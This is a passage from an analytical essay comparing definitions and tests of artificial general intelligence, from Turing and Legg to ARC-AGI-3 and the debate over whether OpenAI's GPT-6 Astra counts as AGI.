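What people *can* do also differs from what they *typically* do. For example, people can write symphonies, but very few do. Legg now treats these as two stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thinking, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's wording fits full AGI better, so two leaders of the same company could use nearly the same words to describe machines that would arrive years apart.

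In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called Legg's social media wording a "subtle redefinition" that moved the goalposts, because it differed from how the two had publicly discussed the term a year earlier. Legg still uses the lower stage for his forecasts. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* said that he thought it was too early to say AGI had been achieved. It also gave DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition doesn't include the words "most" or "virtually all", so it presumably means every capability.

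Hassabis still uses a list of abilities to explain why current systems fall short. In an April 2026 interview, covered by Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. Gottfredson's sentence also includes reasoning and learning from experience, but he may not have taken them from her, since anyone who studied where the systems go wrong might pick the same abilities.

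### Learning and mechanism

Later definitions also reuse Voss's idea that general intelligence is an ability to learn. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2015 that AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". François Chollet, another AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions of this kind because they come with an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. They argue that definitions based on performance require testers to add benchmarks endlessly.

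Kriuk objects that "learning" could mean following a prompt, extra training or complete retraining. A language model can pick up a new task from two examples in seconds, but only after training on a vast amount of text, so how fast it learns depends on whether that training counts. Chollet's definition allows for this by measuring skill relative to a system's prior knowledge and experience. An examiner must then estimate how much experience a model has had, which is difficult when its developer keeps the training data secret.

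Few recent definitions rest on a unifying mechanism. Kriuk says the proposed mechanisms are often impossible to compute or verify, or too abstract to falsify. AIXI, for example, cannot be computed. A company that hopes to announce AGI also has little reason to tie the announcement to one design.

### Nine definitions and six principles

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, criticised each, and drew six principles from them. Legg and Hutter had done roughly the same for intelligence.

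In "Levels of AGI", Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and their colleagues reviewed earlier definitions. They thought Turing's test mostly showed how easy it is to fool people. They rejected Searle's "strong AI" as impractical because scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness, and considered Gubrud's comparison with the brain unnecessary because modern neural networks succeed without learning as people do. They found Legg's own early definition unclear about which tasks and which people it meant, but approved of Shanahan's emphasis on learning. They worried that OpenAI's definition leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as artistic creativity, and that it seems to require companies to deploy a system before anyone can call it AGI.

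Their other three examples were more recent. Marcus had proposed five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that failed some of them might not be AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, had proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. They thought this test was too narrow and might encourage bad behaviour. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already general. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough.

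The six principles are:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Consider both the range of tasks and how well the system performs them.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Ask whether a system could do the work, not whether anyone has deployed it.
5. Test with realistic tasks that people value, whether or not they have economic value.
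6. Define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The first and third follow what Morris and colleagues say most definitions do. The fourth corrects a fault they found in the Charter. The sixth draws less on the nine definitions, and they support it by analogy with the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They also say that all nine definitions emphasise generality to some degree, but that emphasis is hard to see in Searle's. Like Legg and Hutter, they were arguing for a particular view as well as summarising other people's.

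Morris and colleagues then matched earlier definitions to levels of performance. They thought that Legg's, Shanahan's and Suleyman's best fit the level at which a system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They put OpenAI's at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, which depends on reading "outperform humans" as outperforming nearly everyone who is good at the job. Another reader might take it to mean outperforming the typical worker.

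Their comparison with skilled adults is more precise than one with "humans", but it is also more demanding than it sounds, because on each task they compare the machine only with people who have the relevant skill. A system at the median would write contracts as well as the median lawyer, translate as well as the median translator, and so on through most cognitive tasks. No single person can do that, so this standard is much harder to meet than the one in Minsky's prediction, which was an average human being.

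They explicitly left open which tasks make up generality, what proportion a system must pass, and whether some tasks are required. They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent but still fail at some things.

Other researchers have built on the framework. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses the six principles to define three levels. The lowest, "Embryonic AGI", requires a system to match or beat people at specific benchmark tasks, which Deep Blue might have done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* presents the 2023 levels as a first step and its own taxonomy as a way to measure progress. That taxonomy is again a list of human abilities, although the 2023 framework came out of criticism of older definitions.

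Later papers can also credit a definition to the wrong source. In a table of definitions, Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the Charter sentence to Morris and colleagues, then list it again under OpenAI. A reader who relied on the first entry would think that Google DeepMind had adopted OpenAI's definition.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) discusses Morris and colleagues together with Adams and colleagues, as accounts that at first seem to offer only a common language for comparing systems. Both teams wanted a shared framework for measuring progress. But anyone who selects tasks that "people value" has to decide which people, so such a framework is unlikely to be neutral.

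### The definitions side by side

METR quotes both OpenAI and Morris and colleagues. Its overview uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that take months. The table compares this definition with seven others on the five open choices.

| Definition | Which tasks | Compared with whom | How well | Conditions | How results combine |
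|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, from Nilsson: "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" | Paid work | Not stated | Well enough to automate | General-purpose, teachable system | "Most" |
| OpenAI: "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better | "Highly autonomous" | "Most" |
| Bubeck and colleagues, from Gottfredson: "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
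| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Cognitive tasks | "Humans" | Able to do them | Not stated | "Pretty much any" |
| Amodei: "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | Fields such as biology and programming | A Nobel Prize winner | "Smarter" | A remote worker's tools; tasks of up to weeks | "Most" |
| Legg: "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" | Cognitive tasks people can typically do | A typical person | Better | Not stated | "Virtually all" |
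| *A Definition of AGI*: "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Abilities from a psychological theory | A well-educated adult | Equal | Not stated | Left to a test battery |
| METR: "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level" | Non-physical work | Experts | Expert level | Includes projects of several months | "Vast majority" |

Physical skills have largely disappeared from definitions of AGI since Minsky wanted a machine that could grease a car. The 2012 roadmap still included touch, smell and the use of tools. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Dropping physical skills makes testing cheaper, but it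 happened partly because machines were failing at them.

Later authors have been more specific about whom to compare the machine with, but their choices range from a typical person to a Nobel laureate. They have been less specific about conditions such as time and cost. In the table, only Amodei and METR mention how long the tasks should take, and no definition sets a cost. A machine that writes better contracts than a lawyer but charges ten times as much might satisfy OpenAI's definition and still attract no clients.

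Words like "most" and "virtually all" are vague, and applying them also requires something to count. None of these definitions gives a complete list of tasks, and bookkeeping could be one task or fifty, depending on how finely it is divided. Economic value avoids this problem because money provides a common unit, but it makes whether a machine qualifies depend on wages. If the pay of the four lawyers in the small town fell by half, the share of the town's work, by value, at which the machine outperforms people would fall from 62.5 per cent to about 45 per cent. The machine would no longer outperform people at most of the town's economically valuable work, although it had not changed, and competition from it might be why the lawyers' pay had fallen.

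## What happens when a list of abilities is turned into a test?

Anyone who tests a machine has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as passing, even if the definition specifies neither. The oldest approach is to choose one task that seems to require every ability on the list and assume that a machine that can do it has them all.

### One task that stands for the others

Chess was an early candidate for such a test. In 1958 Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. They added that chess might have a trick, as the wheel is a trick for doing the work of a leg, but that none was in sight. In 2013 MIRI pointed out that machines had beaten the best human players some 15 years earlier and that AGI still seemed decades away.

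Turing's imitation game leaves fewer choices open than chess does. The task is a typed conversation, the comparison is with a person, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the game, put off setting the exact rules for its $100,000 top award until a program had won a smaller one. MIRI expected those rules to require a machine to fool half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation, with sound and pictures as well as text.

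The problem is that the game rewards seeming human. Legg and Hutter note that a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing mistakes. In one contest a person failed, and a judge explained that no human being would know so much about Shakespeare. For decades the game was also too hard to guide research, and when the Loebner organisers made it easier by restricting the conversation, the best entrants concentrated even more on faking human weaknesses. It may now be too easy, since language models pass some versions of it, according to Morris and colleagues, who do not accept this as evidence of AGI.

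In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into the coffee test in 2012. The robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard. The test specifies the task and the most important condition, that the robot has never seen the house, but not the time allowed, the number of houses or how good the coffee must be.

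The coffee test is narrow, so a specialised machine might pass it. MIRI gives self-driving cars as a precedent. In the 1960s, a car that could drive itself through real traffic might have looked like proof of AGI, but Google made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand. A company could similarly train a robot on thousands of American kitchens. The robot would then be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house but would be useless for anything else.

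Goertzel's robot student, which has to earn a university degree, avoids this problem because a degree covers many subjects. But the test comes too late to help anyone build such a machine, because a robot that drops out in its second year gets the same failing result as one that never enrolled. MIRI listed the degree as probably harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but that order may be wrong for machines. A language model can write a passable essay without being able to lift a cup, so it might finish most of a degree before any robot could make the coffee.

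Nilsson's employment test has the broadest coverage. He first required programs to do the jobs people ordinarily do, then required only the potential to automate them, because many of today's jobs will disappear. MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence. Unlike the robot student, this gives partial credit, because an examiner can count the exams a machine passes. But MIRI admitted that probably no single person could pass a long list of them. One system would also have to take all the exams, because otherwise a company could enter a different program for each job.

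In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) tried to fix the weaknesses of the single test by letting a judge invent it. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a browser and video calls. The judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions, but they can't prepare for a job that nobody has announced. However, one judge sets one job, so a machine that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper, and two judges could set jobs of very different difficulty.

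### Eleven proposals on twelve properties

In 2007, Legg and Hutter compared eleven ways of testing or defining machine intelligence. Four were versions of the Turing test, including one in which the machine poses as a toddler. The others included a test of how well a program compresses text, which depends on predicting what comes next, and a plan to rate machines by having them compete, as chess players are rated.

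Legg and Hutter rated eleven proposals "yes", "debatable", "no" or "unknown" on twelve properties. A good proposal should be valid, informative and unbiased, cover a wide range of ability, apply to any kind of system, and take account of learning. It should also rest on fundamental ideas that won't change with technology, and be formal, objective, fully defined, practical and not centred on humans. The Turing test got a "no" on most of these. Their own proposal, universal intelligence, was the only one rated "yes" or "debatable" on every property.

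Legg and Hutter admit that some of the ratings are debatable. They rate their own measure generously for practicality, since they explain in the same paper that nobody can turn it directly into a test. They could defend the rating only if they expected somebody to find a good approximation. Their choice of properties also favours their measure, because a test that compares machines with people loses marks for being centred on humans. Most definitions of AGI make that comparison.

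Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that these tests are based on the assumption that the person taking them isn't just a collection of specialised routines for answering IQ questions. A computer program could be exactly that, with separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Adding more kinds of test makes it harder for such a program to score well, but somebody still has to decide which kinds to add.

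### A grid of performance and generality

The 2023 framework from Morris and colleagues is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. Test results could fill in the grid, but they did not write a test.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | A service that passes tasks to human workers |
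| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
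| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system's general rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Deep Blue is rated three levels higher as a narrow system, but playing better chess would not earn it a general rating.

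A critic can show that a system does not deserve a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it does deserve the level is harder, because nobody can list every task. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, until the remaining failures are too odd or specialised to matter in practice. They also rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but note that most users can't write prompts good enough to get that quality. They think it might be fair to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace.

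The grid has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality, so a machine that matched the median skilled adult on 40 per cent of tasks would get the same rating as one that did so on 5 per cent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out several levels of generality instead.

### A battery with a total

*A Definition of AGI* goes further and produces a score. Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to turn their standard, a well-educated adult, into a set of tests. Psychologists built this theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

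The battery has ten domains worth 10 per cent each, and a machine that gets full marks in all of them is an AGI.

| Domain | One thing it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | History and science | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
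| Working memory | Updating a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating shapes in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain contains narrower abilities, each with its own points. Retrieval, for example, has 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for accuracy. Both models got 4 points for fluency and none for accuracy because they made things up too often.

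Weighting abilities equally is a judgment about how much each one matters. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Learning to process sound added 6 points, as much as improving from limited to exceptional mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say that other schemes could be reasonable.

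The "well-educated adult" is also less definite than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues use full marks to represent someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which they distinguish from merely having a college degree. Most people with degrees would presumably score below 100 per cent and so fall short of the standard, but the paper reports no scores for actual adults.

The battery describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to cheat and slower to go out of date. But two graders can give the same model different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little. GPT-5 scored 58 per cent in the first version of the paper.

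### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can raise scores on most AI tests by using more training data and computing power. With enough of both, a system can become skilled at almost any known task without getting better at unfamiliar ones. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

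The definition requires an examiner to allow for a system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalisation difficulty of the new task (how far it departs from that practice). If two students get the same mark in Spanish after a year, but one of them grew up speaking Italian, the other has learned more efficiently. An exam that repeated the exercises from class would show little about either student, because its generalisation difficulty would be close to zero.

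Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts this into practice with grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is supposed to be new to the solver, so practice shouldn't help. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people are believed to have from birth, which *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) lists as the idea of an object, the idea that things act towards goals, counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry. In theory, people and machines therefore start with the same prior knowledge.

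AI systems did poorly on the first set, ARC-AGI-1, for several years, until reasoning models came close to solving it and the designers released a harder one. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains the scoring in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before the launch, it had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and a machine that needs more actions than that counts as less efficient than people.

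Turning a list of abilities into a test settles most of the choices the list leaves open. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games set the tasks, the comparison group and the unit of efficiency. The median for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so the comparison is slightly harder than one with the typical player.

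Actions measure only part of what Chollet meant by experience, however. They leave out the training a model had before the test and the moves it tries out in its reasoning before acting. The set-up also affects scores. ARC Prize reports one score with the same interface for every model and another that lets a model carry its hidden reasoning forward in its maker's own way, and GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the two differed by 37 points. Generalisation difficulty is even harder to measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker objects that he has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. ARC tries to make every task unfamiliar instead of calculating how unfamiliar each one is.

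A correct answer may not show that the solver has learned a skill, either. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model that produces the right grid can apply the same rule to closely related problems, as a person who understood the rule normally could. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra came close to one. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

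### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), whose authors include Legg and Morris, combines a list of human abilities with a comparison against real people. The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

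A system does several tasks in different formats for each faculty. The tasks stay private so developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. Each system gets ten such results, and there is no rule for combining them into one score.

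The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would be easier to beat at specialised work than the skilled adults used in the 2023 levels, although the new tasks are meant to test basic faculties rather than professional skills.

Being above the median on all ten faculties is still a demanding standard. If people's abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would meet it. Abilities tend to go together, so the true figure is higher, but most people would presumably be below the median on at least one faculty.

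Burnell and colleagues have not yet put their framework into practice. They say good tests exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps remain for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also found drawbacks both to allowing tools and to forbidding them. A memory test that asks about historical events measures searching if the system can use the internet, but without internet access the test no longer describes the product people use. They prefer to test whole systems with their built-in tools and to give the people in the sample the same tools.

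### Ten results and one verdict

A profile of a machine's abilities is informative, but to say yes or no to whether the machine is AGI, someone has to choose a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a machine is tested in ten domains, with scores capped at 100 per cent, which is human level. It scores 100 per cent in six domains, 50 per cent in two, and zero in the other two.

| What the definition requires | Result | Does the machine qualify? |
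|---|---|---|
| Human level in most domains | 6 out of 10 | Yes |
| Human level in the median domain | 100% | Yes |
| Human level on average | 70% | No |
| Human level in at least eight domains | 6 out of 10 | No |
| Human level in all domains | Lowest score is 0% | No |

Nobody disputes the machine's scores, and two of the five rules count it as AGI. The rule about eight domains resembles one that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they chose ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

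Small changes in the scoring also change whether the machine qualifies. If the battery had no upper limit and the machine scored 150 per cent in its six good domains, its average would be 100 per cent and it would qualify on that rule, despite scoring zero in two domains. If the original scoring were kept but each of the two failed domains were split in half, the machine would reach human level in six of twelve domains, which isn't most, and its average would fall to 58 per cent.

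Real test batteries differ in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate domains for working memory, storing long-term memories and retrieving them, so memory is worth 30 per cent of their total. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty out of ten. A machine with a poor memory and no other weakness would look considerably worse on the first list.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. But they also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which suggests a stricter rule. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent overall with a zero for memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

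*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, based on a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls the result down. As p falls further, the result gets closer to the weakest score. Fourati calculates the result for every p between −1 and 1 and averages these results. On this measure GPT-5 drops from 58 per cent to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7.

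The measure does emphasise weaknesses, but the exact figure depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other nine scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing them with 1 per cent instead would give about 39 per cent, yet hardly any memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of 1 per cent. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is more believable than 58 because GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because the two percentages measure different things and need not match.

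*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) contains one of the strictest rules. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, learning and social interaction, and requires a system's worst result in each family to pass a threshold.

The right rule depends on the purpose. Gubrud worried about machines that could replace people in essentially every phase of a war. For that purpose the weakest domain matters most, because one phase that still needed people would slow down the whole operation. A company that can hire people for whatever its software does badly may care more about the share of tasks the software does well.

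### Do human tests work on machines?

A test is valid if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. Psychologists have checked this for IQ tests by comparing people's scores with other facts about them, and found, for example, that the scores predict success at school fairly well. That evidence is about people, and in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call it an "ontological error" to treat a machine's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. Psychologists calibrate such a test for a particular population, which doesn't include machines. The paper recommends that researchers build and validate tests for AI from scratch. Olawale Salaudeen, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which came out three months later.

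Researchers have since tried human questionnaires on language models, with conflicting results. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with how the models behaved on realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases a better score went with worse behaviour. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports that four older models' answers to a questionnaire about accepting new technology generally met the usual criteria of validity. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce the pattern of people's answers without having the attitudes behind them.

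Both studies concern attitudes, and the case against testing abilities is weaker. A model can produce a statement that it isn't sexist and then behave as if it were, but a model that solves an equation has shown that it can solve that equation. It's doubtful how much else the solution shows about the model's abilities, because the g factor describes how abilities correlate in people.

Language models' scores do rise and fall together, at least on standard benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated models as if they were people taking an IQ test. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in human testing. Krakauer gives several reasons to doubt this seemingly strong evidence of a general ability. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly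 everything, which makes all the scores rise together. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their makers work to improve results on these same benchmarks.

The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The second figure is based on only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional.

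Even a strong common factor would not show that a machine is general. In 2013 MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" combining many narrow programs. More hardware would improve all the programs, so their scores would be correlated across versions of different sizes, just as scores on different tests are correlated across people. But the system still could not handle a problem that none of its programs covered.

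Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of these objections. They advise graders to rephrase a test's questions or use similar ones, because companies sometimes train on questions very like those in the test. They treat success on a particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient for mastering the task. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that stores nothing from day to day can appear to remember a project if somebody feeds it the entire record each time. This workaround is expensive and fails once the record covers weeks of work. Their separate domain for long-term storage is meant to expose it.

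They could add that their battery relies less on correlations between human abilities than an IQ test does. An IQ test samples a few abilities and is used to infer the rest, while their battery tries to check every major ability separately, more like a driving test that covers parking, reversing and turning. This is a good reply for the abilities on the list, but not for abilities that were left off because every person who has the listed ones has those too.

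It also doesn't justify the way the battery groups abilities. Psychologists put fluency and accuracy of recall under one heading because of how people perform, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored well on fluency and zero on accuracy, so the average of 4 out of 10 doesn't describe either ability. The problem is worse for a test meant to isolate a single faculty, and Burnell and colleagues list this among the main sources of uncertainty in their results.

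Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check psychological tests before using them on computers. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes one way to do this. A nomological network is a set of predictions about how a trait relates to other traits and to things that people can observe. For instance, if a test measures working memory, models that score well should make fewer mistakes in long calculations, but their scores should be only weakly related to their vocabulary. If the predictions fail, either the test or the theory is wrong. Burnell and colleagues say that this kind of evidence is still missing for their ten faculties, because nobody has yet shown how much a weakness in each one affects a system's work in the real world.

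## Why does the same system count as AGI on one definition and not on another?

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, although hardly anybody disputed its test results. The model can write, program, answer questions and operate ordinary computer programs much as a person does.

### The claims and the replies

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), but he left others to decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the launch, he had called it "this blurry thing" in Stratechery's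 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is partly a prediction about how people will use the term.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining it. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already declared AGI earlier in the year, when TechSpot reports he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. AGI can't have arrived both then and with Astra in September unless he meant something different by the word the second time.

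Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly had one, but his claim could still be true. The missing definition is a more serious problem, because without it the claim can't be checked. Marcus was much more positive about the model itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes him calling Astra "pretty impressive" and noting reports that it was "a genuine advance".

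Forrester in turn accused Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped write the educated-adult battery, but then judged Astra by the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence. The bet dates from the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra. But a machine could pass one of his two standards and fail the other.

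Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized a phrase OpenAI has used to describe AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools or memory. Her questions cover most of what Minsky's 1970 prediction left undefined. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

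### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

The Society found a good deal of evidence, most of it from OpenAI. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The Society treats these results as evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence, and says nobody has evaluated Astra directly on others.

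Some of the gaps are in the evidence for older tests. The Society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain. Astra probably converses at least as well as those models did. Relying on their results would be riskier for the coffee test, because conversation gives no evidence that a machine can find things in a kitchen.

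The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Both steps are evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but only the formalisation and verification are evidence of what Astra can do. Gubrud's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, so it would have allowed both to be counted together.

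The Society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." It added that the problem predates current models, citing a 2020 survey that reviewed half a dozen rival proposals. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general".

### One benchmark, two scores

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on its harness, the surrounding software that determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers from one step to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

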